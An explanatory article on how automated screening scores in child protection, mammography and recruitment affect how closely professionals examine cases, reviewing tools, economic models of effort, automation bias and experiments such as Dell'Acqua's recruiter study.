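# How automated screening scores change professional attention to individual cases

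## Screening scores and what attention to a case means

A screening score is a number or band, computed from recorded data, that ranks or flags a case before or while a professional decides it. Judges see such scores when they set bail, recruiters when they sort applications, welfare officials when they choose claims to check, and doctors when they decide which patient or scan comes first. In most of these settings the score is a decision aid, a tool that provides a score, flag or recommendation but leaves the decision to the professional.

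How a screening score affects a professional's attention to a case is a separate question from whether the score is accurate or fair. Attention here means the time the professional spends on the case, the information they look for, the discussions they have about it and how they weigh its facts. A score might reduce, redirect or improve that attention.

Child protection is a well-documented example. When a US agency receives a report about a child, staff either screen it in, sending it for investigation, or screen it out, closing it without one. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has given its call screeners a computed score since August 2016, and the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as the first of its kind in child welfare decisions. Other agencies have followed. In August 2026 the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF)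 put $6 million into pilots in ten more jurisdictions, according to OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026).

### How a score is built and shown

Douglas County, a wealthy outer suburb of Denver, began using a screening score in 2019. In *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) explain how they built it. They started with 221,519 records of past reports from greater Denver and Larimer County, one for each child on each report. They coded each record with facts that state computers already held, such as ages, earlier reports, foster placements, benefit payments and open court cases. After they dropped the variables related to race, 460 predictors remained, including 218 about public benefits and 155 about earlier contact with child welfare or juvenile justice. The outcome they used was whether the agency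 removed the child from home within two years. They fitted a form of logistic regression called lasso, which gives the less useful predictors a weight of zero, to about 70 percent of the records and checked its predictions on the rest.

The model produces a probability of removal for each new report. The developers sorted these probabilities into 20 bands, each holding 5 percent of the region's reports, and numbered them from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest risk). If a report names several children, the whole report receives the highest score among them.

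Score bands rank children by risk but show little about how much the risk differs between them. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports on a randomised trial of a similar tool in another Colorado county. A child there with a score of 1 had less than a 0.5 percent chance of removal within two years, a child with 15 had a 14 percent chance, and a child with 20 had a 48 percent chance. A score of 15 looks three quarters of the way to the top, but it meant about a one in seven chance of removal. The screen showed the probability in a corner, but the workers seem to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20. They also got no explanation of why a particular score was high or low.

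Both Colorado tools leave out the present allegation. The Douglas County model counts the victims, other children and adults on the new report, but it uses nothing about what the caller says happened, as trainers told staff. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, the text of incoming reports never reaches the state servers, so the developers could not have used it. As a result, a child with no record may well get a low score even when the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, although state law requires an investigation. A long record may also produce a high score when the caller describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

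Whether a screening score takes the allegation into account depends on the tool, and even on the version. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) report in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the first version of Allegheny's tool ignored the allegation, but the second, in use from late 2018, included it. They thought the omission might have made the first version less credible to screeners, who had long treated the allegation as a main reason for their decisions.

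The display can also recommend a decision. Under Allegheny's 2019 rules, screeners saw the words "High-Risk Protocol" instead of the score when a report scored above 17 and included a child aged 16 or under. The software then set the decision to "screen in" unless a supervisor changed it and gave a written reason. About 24 percent of reports fell into this group, and another 4 percent carried a recommendation to screen out. For the remaining 72 percent, screeners saw the score on a bar running from green to red, with no recommendation.

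Counties also choose when to show the score. Staff in Douglas County worried that a team shown a high score at the start would send the case for investigation without further thought. After a four-week trial of both orders, the county decided to reveal the score only after the team had reached a decision. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, the team heard the full allegation read aloud, then the score, and then deliberated.

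### Two effects on attention

A score can divide attention among cases by determining which ones get reviewed, in what order, and by how many people. It can also change how a professional examines an individual case. Either effect can occur without the other.

Los Angeles County built its tool largely to divide attention between cases. Its model flags the top 10 percent of new investigations for "enhanced support" and alerts the supervisor. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) explains that missing a conversation or failing to schedule a medical check may be a minor oversight in most low-risk investigations but can have serious consequences in the few complex ones. Many workers and supervisors were also new to the job. Because supervision is scarce, the designers wanted it where mistakes would do the most harm. ACF's *Modernizing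 Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) lists similar uses, including choosing cases for quality review and matching staff to cases by risk.

In medicine, a screening score can determine how many people examine a case. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of mammography screening, software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The same software also supported the radiologists while they read the images, so the trial's design cannot separate the effect of that support from the effect of changing the number of readers.

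It is harder to see how a score changes a worker's attention within a single case. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that Allegheny call workers have, besides the score, the caller's account and hundreds of data elements on the family from several public systems. A worker who gets a single number summarizing those records might stop opening them. They might also listen less closely to the caller, which would be worse where the score doesn't take the call into account. Or a surprising score might prompt them to check the records again.

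The Colorado evidence is mixed on where the score directs staff attention. In mock sessions before the Douglas County launch, staff agreed that the score helped them look beyond the allegation and consider the family's history. Grimon and Mills, using notes from real meetings, suggest that teams spent less effort looking up history and more effort considering the current allegation in light of it. Both accounts could be right, since a team can spend less time looking up a family's history and still give it more weight. But the first relies on what staff said about themselves in a simulation, and the second on an interpretation of written notes.

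### How researchers measure attention

The simplest measure of attention is minutes per case. *Sibyl* (2021) reports that screening teams in a Colorado county, observed working without a model, spent five to ten minutes on each case, with about one to two minutes of discussion before the decision. Much of the total went on working out which facts raised or lowered the likelihood of abuse. Total time does not separate that work from waiting for a database to load, so if a tool cuts a seven-minute case to six, the change alone does not show whether the team spent less time typing or thinking.

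Computer logs can show which records a professional opened, but not whether they read them. Screening scores make these logs harder to interpret, because a score summarises the same records. A worker who opens fewer of them may have neglected the case, or may have sensibly relied on the score instead of searching.

The content of a team's discussions is a closer measure of how it weighs the facts. Researchers can record meetings or analyse notes to see whether the team discusses the child's present circumstances or only the score. Notes can omit considerations that someone raised, however. Grimon and Mills found the score recorded in 73 percent of the cases where it was available, and they think this probably underestimates its use, since teams may have consulted the score and forgotten to note it.

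When a case is an image, researchers can measure attention by tracking the reader's eyes. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected lesions. When the box was correct, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer than they did without it. They also spent 4.9 seconds more on the whole image and covered more of the lungs. An earlier mammography study that Matsumoto and colleagues cite found that coverage of the breast fell with AI support, so the effect may depend on the task. All three radiologists read the images with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later, so some of the extra time may reflect unfamiliarity. The analysis also included only 247 of 288 paired readings because some eye-tracking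 data was lost.

A deeper weakness of gaze as a measure of attention is that people can look at something and fail to notice it. In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules and inserted an image of a gorilla that was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty did not report it, although 12 of them had looked straight at it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. A missed finding is also weak evidence about where someone's attention was. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most did not clearly establish this kind of blindness as the cause of the errors.

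Overrides are an attractive measure of attention because agencies already record them. An override is a decision that departs from the score or its recommendation, as when an Allegheny supervisor screens out a report that the software has set to "screen in". The number of overrides depends on where the agency draws its thresholds and on how much paperwork a departure requires. In Allegheny's 2019 scheme, 72 percent of reports had no recommendation to depart from. A supervisor can also override the tool without examining individual cases, for example by always rejecting high scores for one type of family.

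A less familiar measure asks how far decisions still respond to facts that the score omits. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) turns this into a statistical test for predictions, and *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts it to actions, using college advisers as the case. The hypothesis under test is

A ⊥ Y | X

where X is the recorded data available to an algorithm, A is the professional's action and Y is the later outcome. In words: once X is known, the action carries no further information about the outcome. Suppose a doctor sees many pairs of patients with identical recorded data, and in each pair admits one and sends the other home. If the admitted patients turn out to be sicker more often, the hypothesis fails, and the doctor probably drew on something outside the data.

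The association between professionals' actions and case outcomes is a closer measure of attention than time spent, but it requires outcome data. It also describes a body of decisions, so it cannot identify a single neglected case. When the action is an intervention, it may itself change the outcome. For example, an adviser's help may change a student's results, so action and outcome can be associated even if the adviser chose students at random. *Discretion in the Loop* therefore treats the association as a necessary condition for expert targeting and does not claim that it is sufficient.

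### Agreement, deference and override

The easiest figure to compute from agency records is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the decision matches the score, whatever the reason. It is also easy to misread. In a set of 1,000 cases, for example, the score might flag 100 and an official who has never seen the score might also flag 100, with 40 cases flagged by both.

| | Official flags | Official does not flag | Total |
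|---|---|---|---|
| Score flags | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Score does not flag | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The score and the official agree on 880 of the 1,000 cases, or 88 percent, even though the score did not influence the official. Both flag 40 of these cases and neither flags the other 840, which account for most of the agreement. If the official had picked 100 cases at random, the expected overlap would have been 10 cases and the expected agreement rate would still have been 82 percent.

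Suppose the official then sees the score and replaces 20 of the cases they had flagged with 20 that the score flags. Agreement rises by four points, to 92 percent, even though 40 decisions have changed, which is a lot for an official who flags only 100 cases.

Real case records also show that staff decisions can agree with a score that did not influence them. Before Douglas County had its tool, the developers scored old reports that staff had already decided on. Staff had screened out 54 percent of the children with a score of 1 and screened in somewhat under 60 percent of those with a score of 20. In Allegheny, screeners had been investigating about three in four of the highest-risk cases before the tool existed, according to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Someone who saw the same figures after the launch might have concluded that staff were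 following the score.

Deference, more narrowly, means moving a decision towards the score without checking the score against the facts of the case. To establish it, a researcher needs to know what the professional would have decided without the score and whether they checked it. If a screener sees a 19, rereads the file and changes their mind because of an earlier report they had overlooked, they have moved towards the score but not deferred to it. A more troubling case for research is a screener who would have investigated anyway but may now see the 19 and investigate without reading the file. The screener has stopped examining the case, but the decision and the agreement rate stay the same.

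### When less attention is enough

Less attention to some cases is not necessarily a loss, because the time saved can go to harder ones. A team with 160 minutes for 20 reports could spend eight minutes on each. If it can settle the 12 clear reports in five minutes each, it has 100 minutes left for the eight harder ones, or 12.5 minutes each.

The MASAI trial is the strongest evidence that such a trade can work. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, among the trial's 105,915 women, AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44.2 percent. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 under standard double reading, with no significant increase in false positives. Cancers that surfaced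 between screening rounds, a check on what the readers missed, were 12 percent less common with AI support, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

Whether the trade carries over to other fields depends on how well the score separates clear cases from hard ones, and on whether managers leave the saved time with the staff or fill it with more cases. In test data for the Los Angeles model, the agency had placed 56.9 percent of the flagged children in foster care within two years, against 8 percent of the others. Despite this sharp separation, the flagged group contained only 40.8 percent of all the children who went into care. If staff had divided their attention strictly by score, the other 59 percent would have received less of it.

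## Why a score could change how closely a professional looks

An agency can use a score to decide how many people review a case, but it has less control over how closely any of them reads the file. Economists and psychologists have suggested several ways in which seeing a score could change that. The professional might read less, read as much as before but make worse use of it, or read more. Several of these mechanisms can lead to the same decision, so a record of who agreed with the score is usually not enough to tell them apart.

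### Saving effort

Reading a file takes time and concentration, so it is worth doing only if it improves the decision enough. When a score is usually right, reading the file has less room to improve the decision.

Suppose an official gets 60 percent of cases right by guessing and 85 percent right after reading the full file. They value each percentage point of accuracy at one point and subtract 15 points for reading. They might work without a score, with a strong score or with a weaker one.

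| | Right without reading | Right after reading | Reading, less its cost | Choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 60% | 85% | 70 | Reads | 85% |
| Strong score | 80% | 90% | 75 | Skips | 80% |
| Weaker score | 70% | 88% | 73 | Reads | 88% |

The official reads a case only when reading adds more than 15 points. Reading adds 25 points without a score, 18 with the weaker score and 10 with the strong one, so the official skips it only when given the strong score. The strong score therefore leads to worse decisions than the weaker score or no score at all. The official still gains, because 80 points without reading is better than the 70 left after subtracting for the time spent reading. The people whose cases are decided are worse off, unless the official spends the saved time on cases where it does more good.

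The result also depends on how burdensome reading is. If the burden were equivalent to 8 points of accuracy, the official would read even with the strong score (82 against 80), and accuracy would reach 90 percent. A lighter caseload or a better records system could reduce the burden to that level without any change to the score.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, develop the same idea for an organisation that must decide whether a person or an AI system has the final say. The person chooses an effort e and learns which option suits them best with probability e. The AI system finds the option that suits the organisation best with probability E, at no extra cost. The person gains b from their own favourite option and βb from the organisation's, where β is at most 1. Effort has a rising marginal cost, g′(e), and the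 person stops where that cost equals the benefit:

g′(e) = (1 − βE)b, if the person has the final say

g′(e) = (1 − E)b, if the AI system has the final say

In both cases, the person makes less effort when the system is better (a higher E), because their own findings are needed less often. They also make less effort when the system's choice is final, since their findings then matter only if the system has found nothing. With b = 1, β = 0.5, E = 0.6 and an effort cost of e²/2, the person's effort is 0.7 when they have authority and 0.4 when they do not. The two levels are equal if β = 1, because a person who wants exactly what the organisation wants has no reason to prefer their own choice to the system's.

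Most screening scores leave formal authority with the professional. Allegheny's is a partial exception because it defaults to "screen in" for the highest-risk reports. The model gives a reason to expect professionals to read less under such a default than with a score alone, even if the default and the score are equally accurate.

Athey and colleagues also show that an organisation may do better with an AI system that is less reliable than the best one it could have. If the person and the organisation want the same thing and effort costs e²/2, with b = 1, the organisation gets its best option with probability 1 − E + E², where E is the probability that the AI system succeeds. That is 100 percent with no AI system, 75 percent with one that succeeds half the time, and 100 percent with a perfect one. The researchers also describe an "antagonistic" system, which the organisation biases towards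 options the person dislikes so that the person works harder to avoid them. Few agencies would buy a worse tool on purpose, but the result shows that an agency cannot learn from the score's accuracy alone how accurate its staff will be when they use it.

Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is closer to screening because the person decides how much to look in each case. A recruiter sees a score, works out the probability that the candidate is good, and then either decides at once or spends effort C to check. Checking always reveals whether the candidate is good, so the recruiter checks only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C.

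Suppose half the candidates are good, checking always reveals which ones, and a recruiter minds doing a check as much as a 20 percent chance of a mistake. Suppose also that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a score of 0.7 means a 70 percent chance that the candidate is good. The recruiter then skips the check for scores below 0.2 or above 0.8. That covers 40 percent of candidates, and the recruiter judges 90 percent of them correctly, so overall accuracy is 96 percent. Accuracy would be 100 percent with a worthless score, because the recruiter would check everyone, and also with a perfect score. It therefore falls and then recovers as the score improves. This U shape depends on the assumption that checking is infallible. Dell'Acqua notes that if checks could be wrong, the curve would look more like a J, with a very accurate score better than none. He also tested the idea on 181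 professional recruiters, and those who had the better AI were less accurate.

The model predicts that people will skim cases where the score leaves little doubt about the outcome and closely read the uncertain ones. Agencies could check this in their logs. For the tool that Grimon and Mills studied, staff would skim the cases of children with a score of 1, who were very unlikely to be removed, and closely read those of children with a score of 20, who had about an even chance of removal. This assumes that removal is the outcome staff care about and that they consider both kinds of error equally bad. If staff also skim the 20s, they are probably treating a high rank as near certainty of removal, and a wish to save effort would not fully explain their behaviour.

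Economists disagree about how general the harm is. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) notes that machine predictions never make decisions worse in a model by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, where attention takes effort and the decision has two options and two possible states. The paper finds that advice can do harm in a wider class of problems. In the worked example above, the harm arises partly because reading is all or nothing. An official who could stop reading as soon as they were 85 percent sure would stop sooner with a score, but would not settle for 80 percent.

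The effect may also be small. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI system's estimate of the probability. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, as the models predict, but the quality of their own information suffered little. Showing them the full prediction was still better than showing a less precise version. However, these were untrained participants checking facts online, and a child protection worker who stops opening records might miss much more.

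### Complacency, anchoring and confirming search

In the economic models, reading is a calculated choice. Psychologists often describe a rougher process, in which people think only as much as seems good enough. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) draws on this work and cites evidence that when a decision aid makes one strategy easier, people tend to adopt it. If the score is on the first screen and the family's records are several clicks away, that alone could lead a professional to rely on the score.

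People may also check less without making any such calculation. Complacency means checking an automated system less because one expects it to be right. Automation bias is the tendency to err by following wrong automated advice or by missing what the system failed to flag. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias also affects both groups, whether people work alone or in teams, and they concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

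Errors of omission matter a great deal in screening because tools fail to flag many serious cases, as in the Los Angeles test data. A worker who trusts the tool to catch serious cases may look less carefully at those it doesn't flag. Serious harm is also rare, which may further reduce workers' attention, since people tend to search less thoroughly for things they seldom find.

Changing the stakes or the instructions is more useful for telling complacency from effort saving than changing the workload. A heavy workload doesn't separate the two, because it also gives people who are saving effort a reason to read less. If an agency warns an official that the score is unreliable for newborns, an official who is saving effort should start reading the files on newborns, while a complacent official may remember the warning and still fail to check. It is also evidence against effort saving if a professional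 opens the record that contradicts the score and doesn't take it in, as when the radiologists looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it, because in the effort models people use whatever they have taken the trouble to learn.

Anchoring occurs when a number seen early pulls a later judgement towards it. An official who sees a score of 18 and then reads the whole file may estimate a higher risk than if they had read the file first, even though they looked at the same facts for the same length of time. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites as evidence experiments by Green and Chen (2019) and by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in which people followed recommendations more closely when they saw them at the start than when they first gave a provisional judgement of their own.

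A difference between officials who see the score first and those who must give a provisional judgement first is limited evidence of anchoring. The second group has already done the reading, so effort saving predicts the same difference. A cleaner test would show officials a number that they know to be random. The number contains no information, so it gives them no reason to skip the file, and nobody could blame them for ignoring it. If their judgements still move towards it, anchoring is the likely cause.

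A professional may also treat a score as a hypothesis to confirm. Suppose a file contains six worrying facts and six reassuring ones, and a worker has time to read six. Without a score, they might read three of each. After a high score, they might start with old removals and police calls, and end up reading five worrying facts and one reassuring one. They read the same number of records in the same time, but come away convinced that the file supports the score. An efficient checker would instead look first for facts that could overturn it. Researchers could not detect this selective reading from minutes per case, but they might from logs of which records people open. They would need to randomly assign different scores to the same file and see whether the choice of records follows the score.

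### Blame for going against the score

Professionals also have to consider what happens if they are wrong. A screener who closes a report with a score of 19 and later learns that the child was badly hurt will have to explain why they disregarded the warning. If the score had been 3, they could point to it in their defence.

McLaughlin and Spiess build a model around this difference. The decision maker chooses between a safe and a risky option after seeing a recommendation. In child protection, investigating is the safe option and closing the report is the risky one. Let c₁ be the cost of investigating a family without need, and c₂ the cost of closing a report on a child who then comes to harm. A decision maker who cares only about these costs closes the report if the probability of harm is no higher than

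c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

Now suppose the tool recommends an investigation, and that closing the report wrongly against this advice costs the decision maker a further Δ in blame. The threshold drops to

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

If c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 4, the screener closes reports with up to a 20 percent risk of harm. If blame adds 5 to c₂, they close reports only up to a 10 percent risk. Suppose the screener puts a report's risk at 15 percent after weighing everything, including what they learned about the family from the recommendation. They would close the report if they didn't face blame, but the threat of blame leads them to investigate, so the recommendation changes the decision beyond the information it provides.

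As the extra blame grows, people follow the recommendation more often, until they depart from it only when they are sure. This wastes information that they have and the tool lacks, and McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings giving any recommendation is worse than giving none. The effect is greatest in cases that remain doubtful after the person has considered all the evidence, because when the facts leave no doubt, there is no risk of error and so no blame to fear.

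In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, unlike the effort models, the harm arises because the decision maker sets aside their own information, which took no effort to get, so the model itself does not predict less reading. Fear of blame might still reduce reading, since there is little point in studying a file if you would not dare to act on what you found. But it could also increase reading, because anyone who wants to override a high score will look for facts to justify it. Time per case is therefore a poor test of whether blame affects decisions. As a better test, an agency could tell one group of staff that it will review only the errors they make when they go against the score, and another that it will review all their errors equally. If blame does affect decisions, the first group should follow the score more closely.

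Professionals are also likely to be blamed more for missing a risk than for being too cautious. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may face some penalty from an insurer but is unlikely to be sued for malpractice. Nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, or how well a rejected applicant would have worked. If this is right, professionals should be more reluctant to override a high-risk score than a low-risk one. The wish to save effort gives no particular reason to expect that difference if the two scores are equally informative and the two errors equally serious.

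The same pattern can arise without an audit. People often feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that this produces the pattern if people treat the recommended action as their reference point. If losses count double, the screener in the example closes reports with a risk of up to 11 percent when the tool recommends investigating, and up to 33 percent when it recommends closing. This effect would persist in an anonymous laboratory task, where people have no audit to fear.

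Paperwork also works differently, because the professional must do it whether or not the override turns out well. In the variant of the model that includes paperwork, people may follow a recommendation they know to be wrong. With the values above, a screener would never close a report against advice if the override form were more trouble to them than a needless investigation.

Following the score more closely makes decisions worse only if the professional's own priorities were right. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if staff already weigh the two errors differently from the agency, pressure to follow the tool could improve decisions, even though staff would use less of what they know. For example, an office that closes too many serious reports might make better decisions if its screeners were afraid to override a high score.

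The model also implies that a tool should give a recommendation less often if people follow it too readily, and that giving none may help in doubtful cases. Showing a score without a written recommendation may not be enough, because a doctor can read a high risk score as advice to order a test, and a screener could read the red end of Allegheny's bar as advice to investigate. For that reason, McLaughlin and Spiess consider withholding middling scores altogether, which loses some information but leaves the person free to use their own.

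### Distrust of the score

The mechanisms described so far mostly move decisions towards the score. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to give computed advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, moves them away from it. It often appears after people have seen an algorithm make a mistake.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed that people lose confidence in a statistical model faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. They ran five studies with between 206 and 1,036 participants each. In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true results. Others saw the results of their own forecasts, or of both, or had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts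 or the model's for ten more students. The model outperformed the people in every study, yet those who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them.

These participants were students and online workers who had to choose one method for all ten forecasts. A professional can use a screening score for one case and discount it for the next, and may know facts that the score does not reflect, so overriding it is not necessarily a sign of aversion. Professionals also differ in how often they find out that a score was wrong. A nurse may learn within the hour that an alarm was false, while a screener may never hear what happened to a family after closing its report. If seeing errors causes aversion, it should be stronger among nurses than among screeners.

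Aversion can even keep a professional reading the file, a possibility that Dell'Acqua also raises. Suppose the official in the earlier example wrongly believes that the strong score is no better than the weaker one. They expect 73 points from reading and 70 from skipping, so they read. Their accuracy will be 85 percent if they ignore the score and 90 percent if they combine it well with the file. Both are better than the 80 percent they would get by trusting the score and skipping the file.

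Professionals may also give a score little weight because they are overconfident in their own judgment, rather than averse to the tool. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that participants responded too little to the AI's predictions because they put too much faith in their own information, though they gave the AI about as much credit as it deserved. An agency that sees many overrides might therefore try to build trust in its tool when staff already trust it enough and overrate their own reading of the file. A researcher could separate the two causes by asking professionals how accurate they think the score and their own judgment are, then checking both answers against outcomes. Aversion should also grow after the tool makes a visible mistake, whereas overconfidence can be present from the first day.

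### Time for the present facts

A score might also take over a part of the job that people do badly. Grimon and Mills suggest that a tool that condenses a family's scattered history lets workers shift their effort to harder parts of the decision. They draw on cognitive load theory, which distinguishes the effort a task requires from the effort added by poor presentation. If they are right, the benefit should be greatest in complex cases, and in their trial harm fell most in those cases.

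The worked example changes if the official can read part of a file. With the strong score, the official skipped the file when the only choices were to read none of it, worth 80 points, or all of it, worth 75. Suppose the score makes the history redundant, and reading only the present allegation takes effort equivalent to 6 points and raises accuracy from 80 to 88 percent. Reading the allegation alone is then worth 82 points, so the official reads it, and accuracy is three percentage points higher than with no score.

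The gain depends on the file containing information that the score leaves out. The two Colorado tools left out the allegation, so workers still had a strong reason to listen to it. If a tool already includes the allegation, reading it will add less, and the official may go back to skipping the file. A more complete score could therefore discourage reading more than a score with an obvious gap would.

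Freed effort and effort saving can both shorten the time per case, and both reduce the number of old records that workers open. But with freed effort, we would expect workers to ask the caller more questions and discuss the child's current situation for longer, while with effort saving we would expect them to do less of both. Even with freed effort, if the score misrepresents the history because two families' records were merged by mistake, a worker who no longer opens those records is unlikely to find out.

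### How the predictions differ

More than one mechanism may operate in the same office, and their effects can cancel out. If half the staff use the saved time to question callers and the other half finish early, the average number of questions might not change. Overrides are especially hard to interpret because most of the mechanisms predict fewer of them. Evidence about which facts people look at and what they do when the score is wrong distinguishes the mechanisms better.

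The table compares professionals who see the score with similar professionals who decide without seeing it. For overrides, the baseline is how often the second group's decisions would differ from the score anyway. Some entries are inferences, since none of the models covers all four measures.

| Mechanism | Time per case | Search | Overrides | Effect of a wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort saving | Less, mainly where the score seems to settle the case | Fewer records | Fewer | Large if the professional skips the file, smaller if they read it |
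| Complacency and automation bias | Less, especially under heavy workloads | Fewer records, or records opened but not taken in | Fewer | Large, including serious cases missed because the score was low |
| Anchoring | No change | No change | Fewer | Moves the judgement part of the way, even after a full reading |
| Confirming search | No change, or more | Tilted towards facts that fit the score | Fewer | Large, and the professional feels surer of the error |
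| Blame | Could go either way | More before an override, perhaps less otherwise | Fewer, above all for high-risk scores | Larger when the score is wrongly high than when it is wrongly low |
| Algorithm aversion | No change, or more | Much as without a score | More, especially after a visible mistake | Small, but a correct score also helps less |
| Freed effort | No change, or less | Less history, more present facts | Could go either way | Small if the present facts expose the error, large if it lies in the history |

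## Experiments with judges, civil servants and recruiters

Agency records rarely show what a professional would have decided without a score, but an experiment can provide a comparison. The researcher gives everyone the same invented or past case and randomly assigns who sees a score, or which score they see. If the groups' decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the score caused the difference. When the researcher also knows the right answer, they can check whether the score improved the decisions.

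### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Dell'Acqua recorded how recruiters read each application as well as what they decided. He hired 181 recruiters, all with at least a year's experience, through an online freelance platform. He paid them their usual hourly rate (about $40 on average) plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and decided whom to call for an interview based only on mathematical ability. The applicants came from an OECD survey that had tested adults' maths, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were right. Recruiters clicked buttons to open the parts of an application, and the software logged the clicks and the time.

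A quarter of the recruiters worked without AI. The others saw recommendations from a tool that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent, or almost always, and Dell'Acqua told them how accurate their tool was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after every decision. The results cover the other 32, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. In the table, the figure for each tool is the average for the group without AI plus his estimate of the tool's effect, adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics.

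| Tool | Agreed with the tool | Correct decisions | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Almost always right | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

The clearest difference was that recruiters with the 75 percent tool spent 50 percent longer on each application than those without AI, or more than five extra minutes over the 32 applications. They opened hardly any more sections, so they must have spent most of the extra time on something other than finding new information, such as rereading or deciding what to make of the recommendation.

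In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters with the 85 percent tool spent about as long on each application as those with no tool. In his model, recruiters without a tool check every candidate, so they should have taken the longest. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the title implies, that people look harder with a weak tool than with a strong one. It gives no sign that a strong tool made recruiters look less than they would have alone.

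The accuracy result is weaker still. Recruiters with the 75 percent tool were correct one percentage point more often than those with the 85 percent tool. If the two tools were equally helpful, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time (p = 0.52).

Dell'Acqua also scored recruiters on a scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The scale runs from 1, for a recruiter who is always wrong and extremely confident, to 10, for one who is always right and extremely confident. The group without AI averaged 7.08, the 85 percent tool added 0.08 and the 75 percent tool added 0.29. The difference between the tools is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The claim that better AI made recruiters less accurate rests mainly on this measure, but recruiters can raise their scores without making more correct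 decisions, by being more confident when right or less confident when wrong.

Experience may have mattered too. The 75 percent tool raised accuracy by 3.1 points among recruiters who considered themselves very experienced and by 0.4 points among the others. With the almost perfect tool, the experienced recruiters gained less than the others (10.9 points against 16.8). Dell'Acqua thinks they were more willing to rely on their own judgement, which helps when the tool is often wrong and hurts when it is nearly always right. That is plausible, but the estimates for these subgroups are imprecise.

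### Whether the algorithm would have done better alone

Collins (2024), in the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same figures. The better tool was right 85 percent of the time by itself, while recruiters who used it were right about 74 percent of the time. He thinks the recruiters interfered too much, and he would remove them altogether from simple prediction tasks like this one.

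The agreement rates make it possible to test this. Let a be the tool's accuracy, o the share of its recommendations that recruiters overrode, and r the share of those overrides that were right. Each right override gains a case the tool would have got wrong, and each wrong one loses a case it would have got right, so

recruiter's accuracy = a + o(2r − 1)

With the 85 percent tool, recruiters overrode about 26 percent of recommendations and were 74.4 percent accurate, which implies that only about 30 percent of their overrides were right. With the 75 percent tool, they overrode about 47 percent, and about half of those overrides were right, so overriding the tool changed their accuracy little. The results for the almost perfect tool can be used to check this method. Every override of that tool should be wrong, so accuracy should equal agreement, and the two figures are 84.8 and 85 percent.

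So Collins is right that, on this task, recruiters with the better tool would have made more correct decisions on average if they had overridden it less. However, Dell'Acqua reports a calculation in which following the better tool more often lowers performance. The calculation compares the two middle groups and assumes that the tool recruiters were given affected their accuracy only by changing how often they followed it. But the tools gave different recommendations too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of following them. The result is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero when performance is measured as right or wrong decisions.

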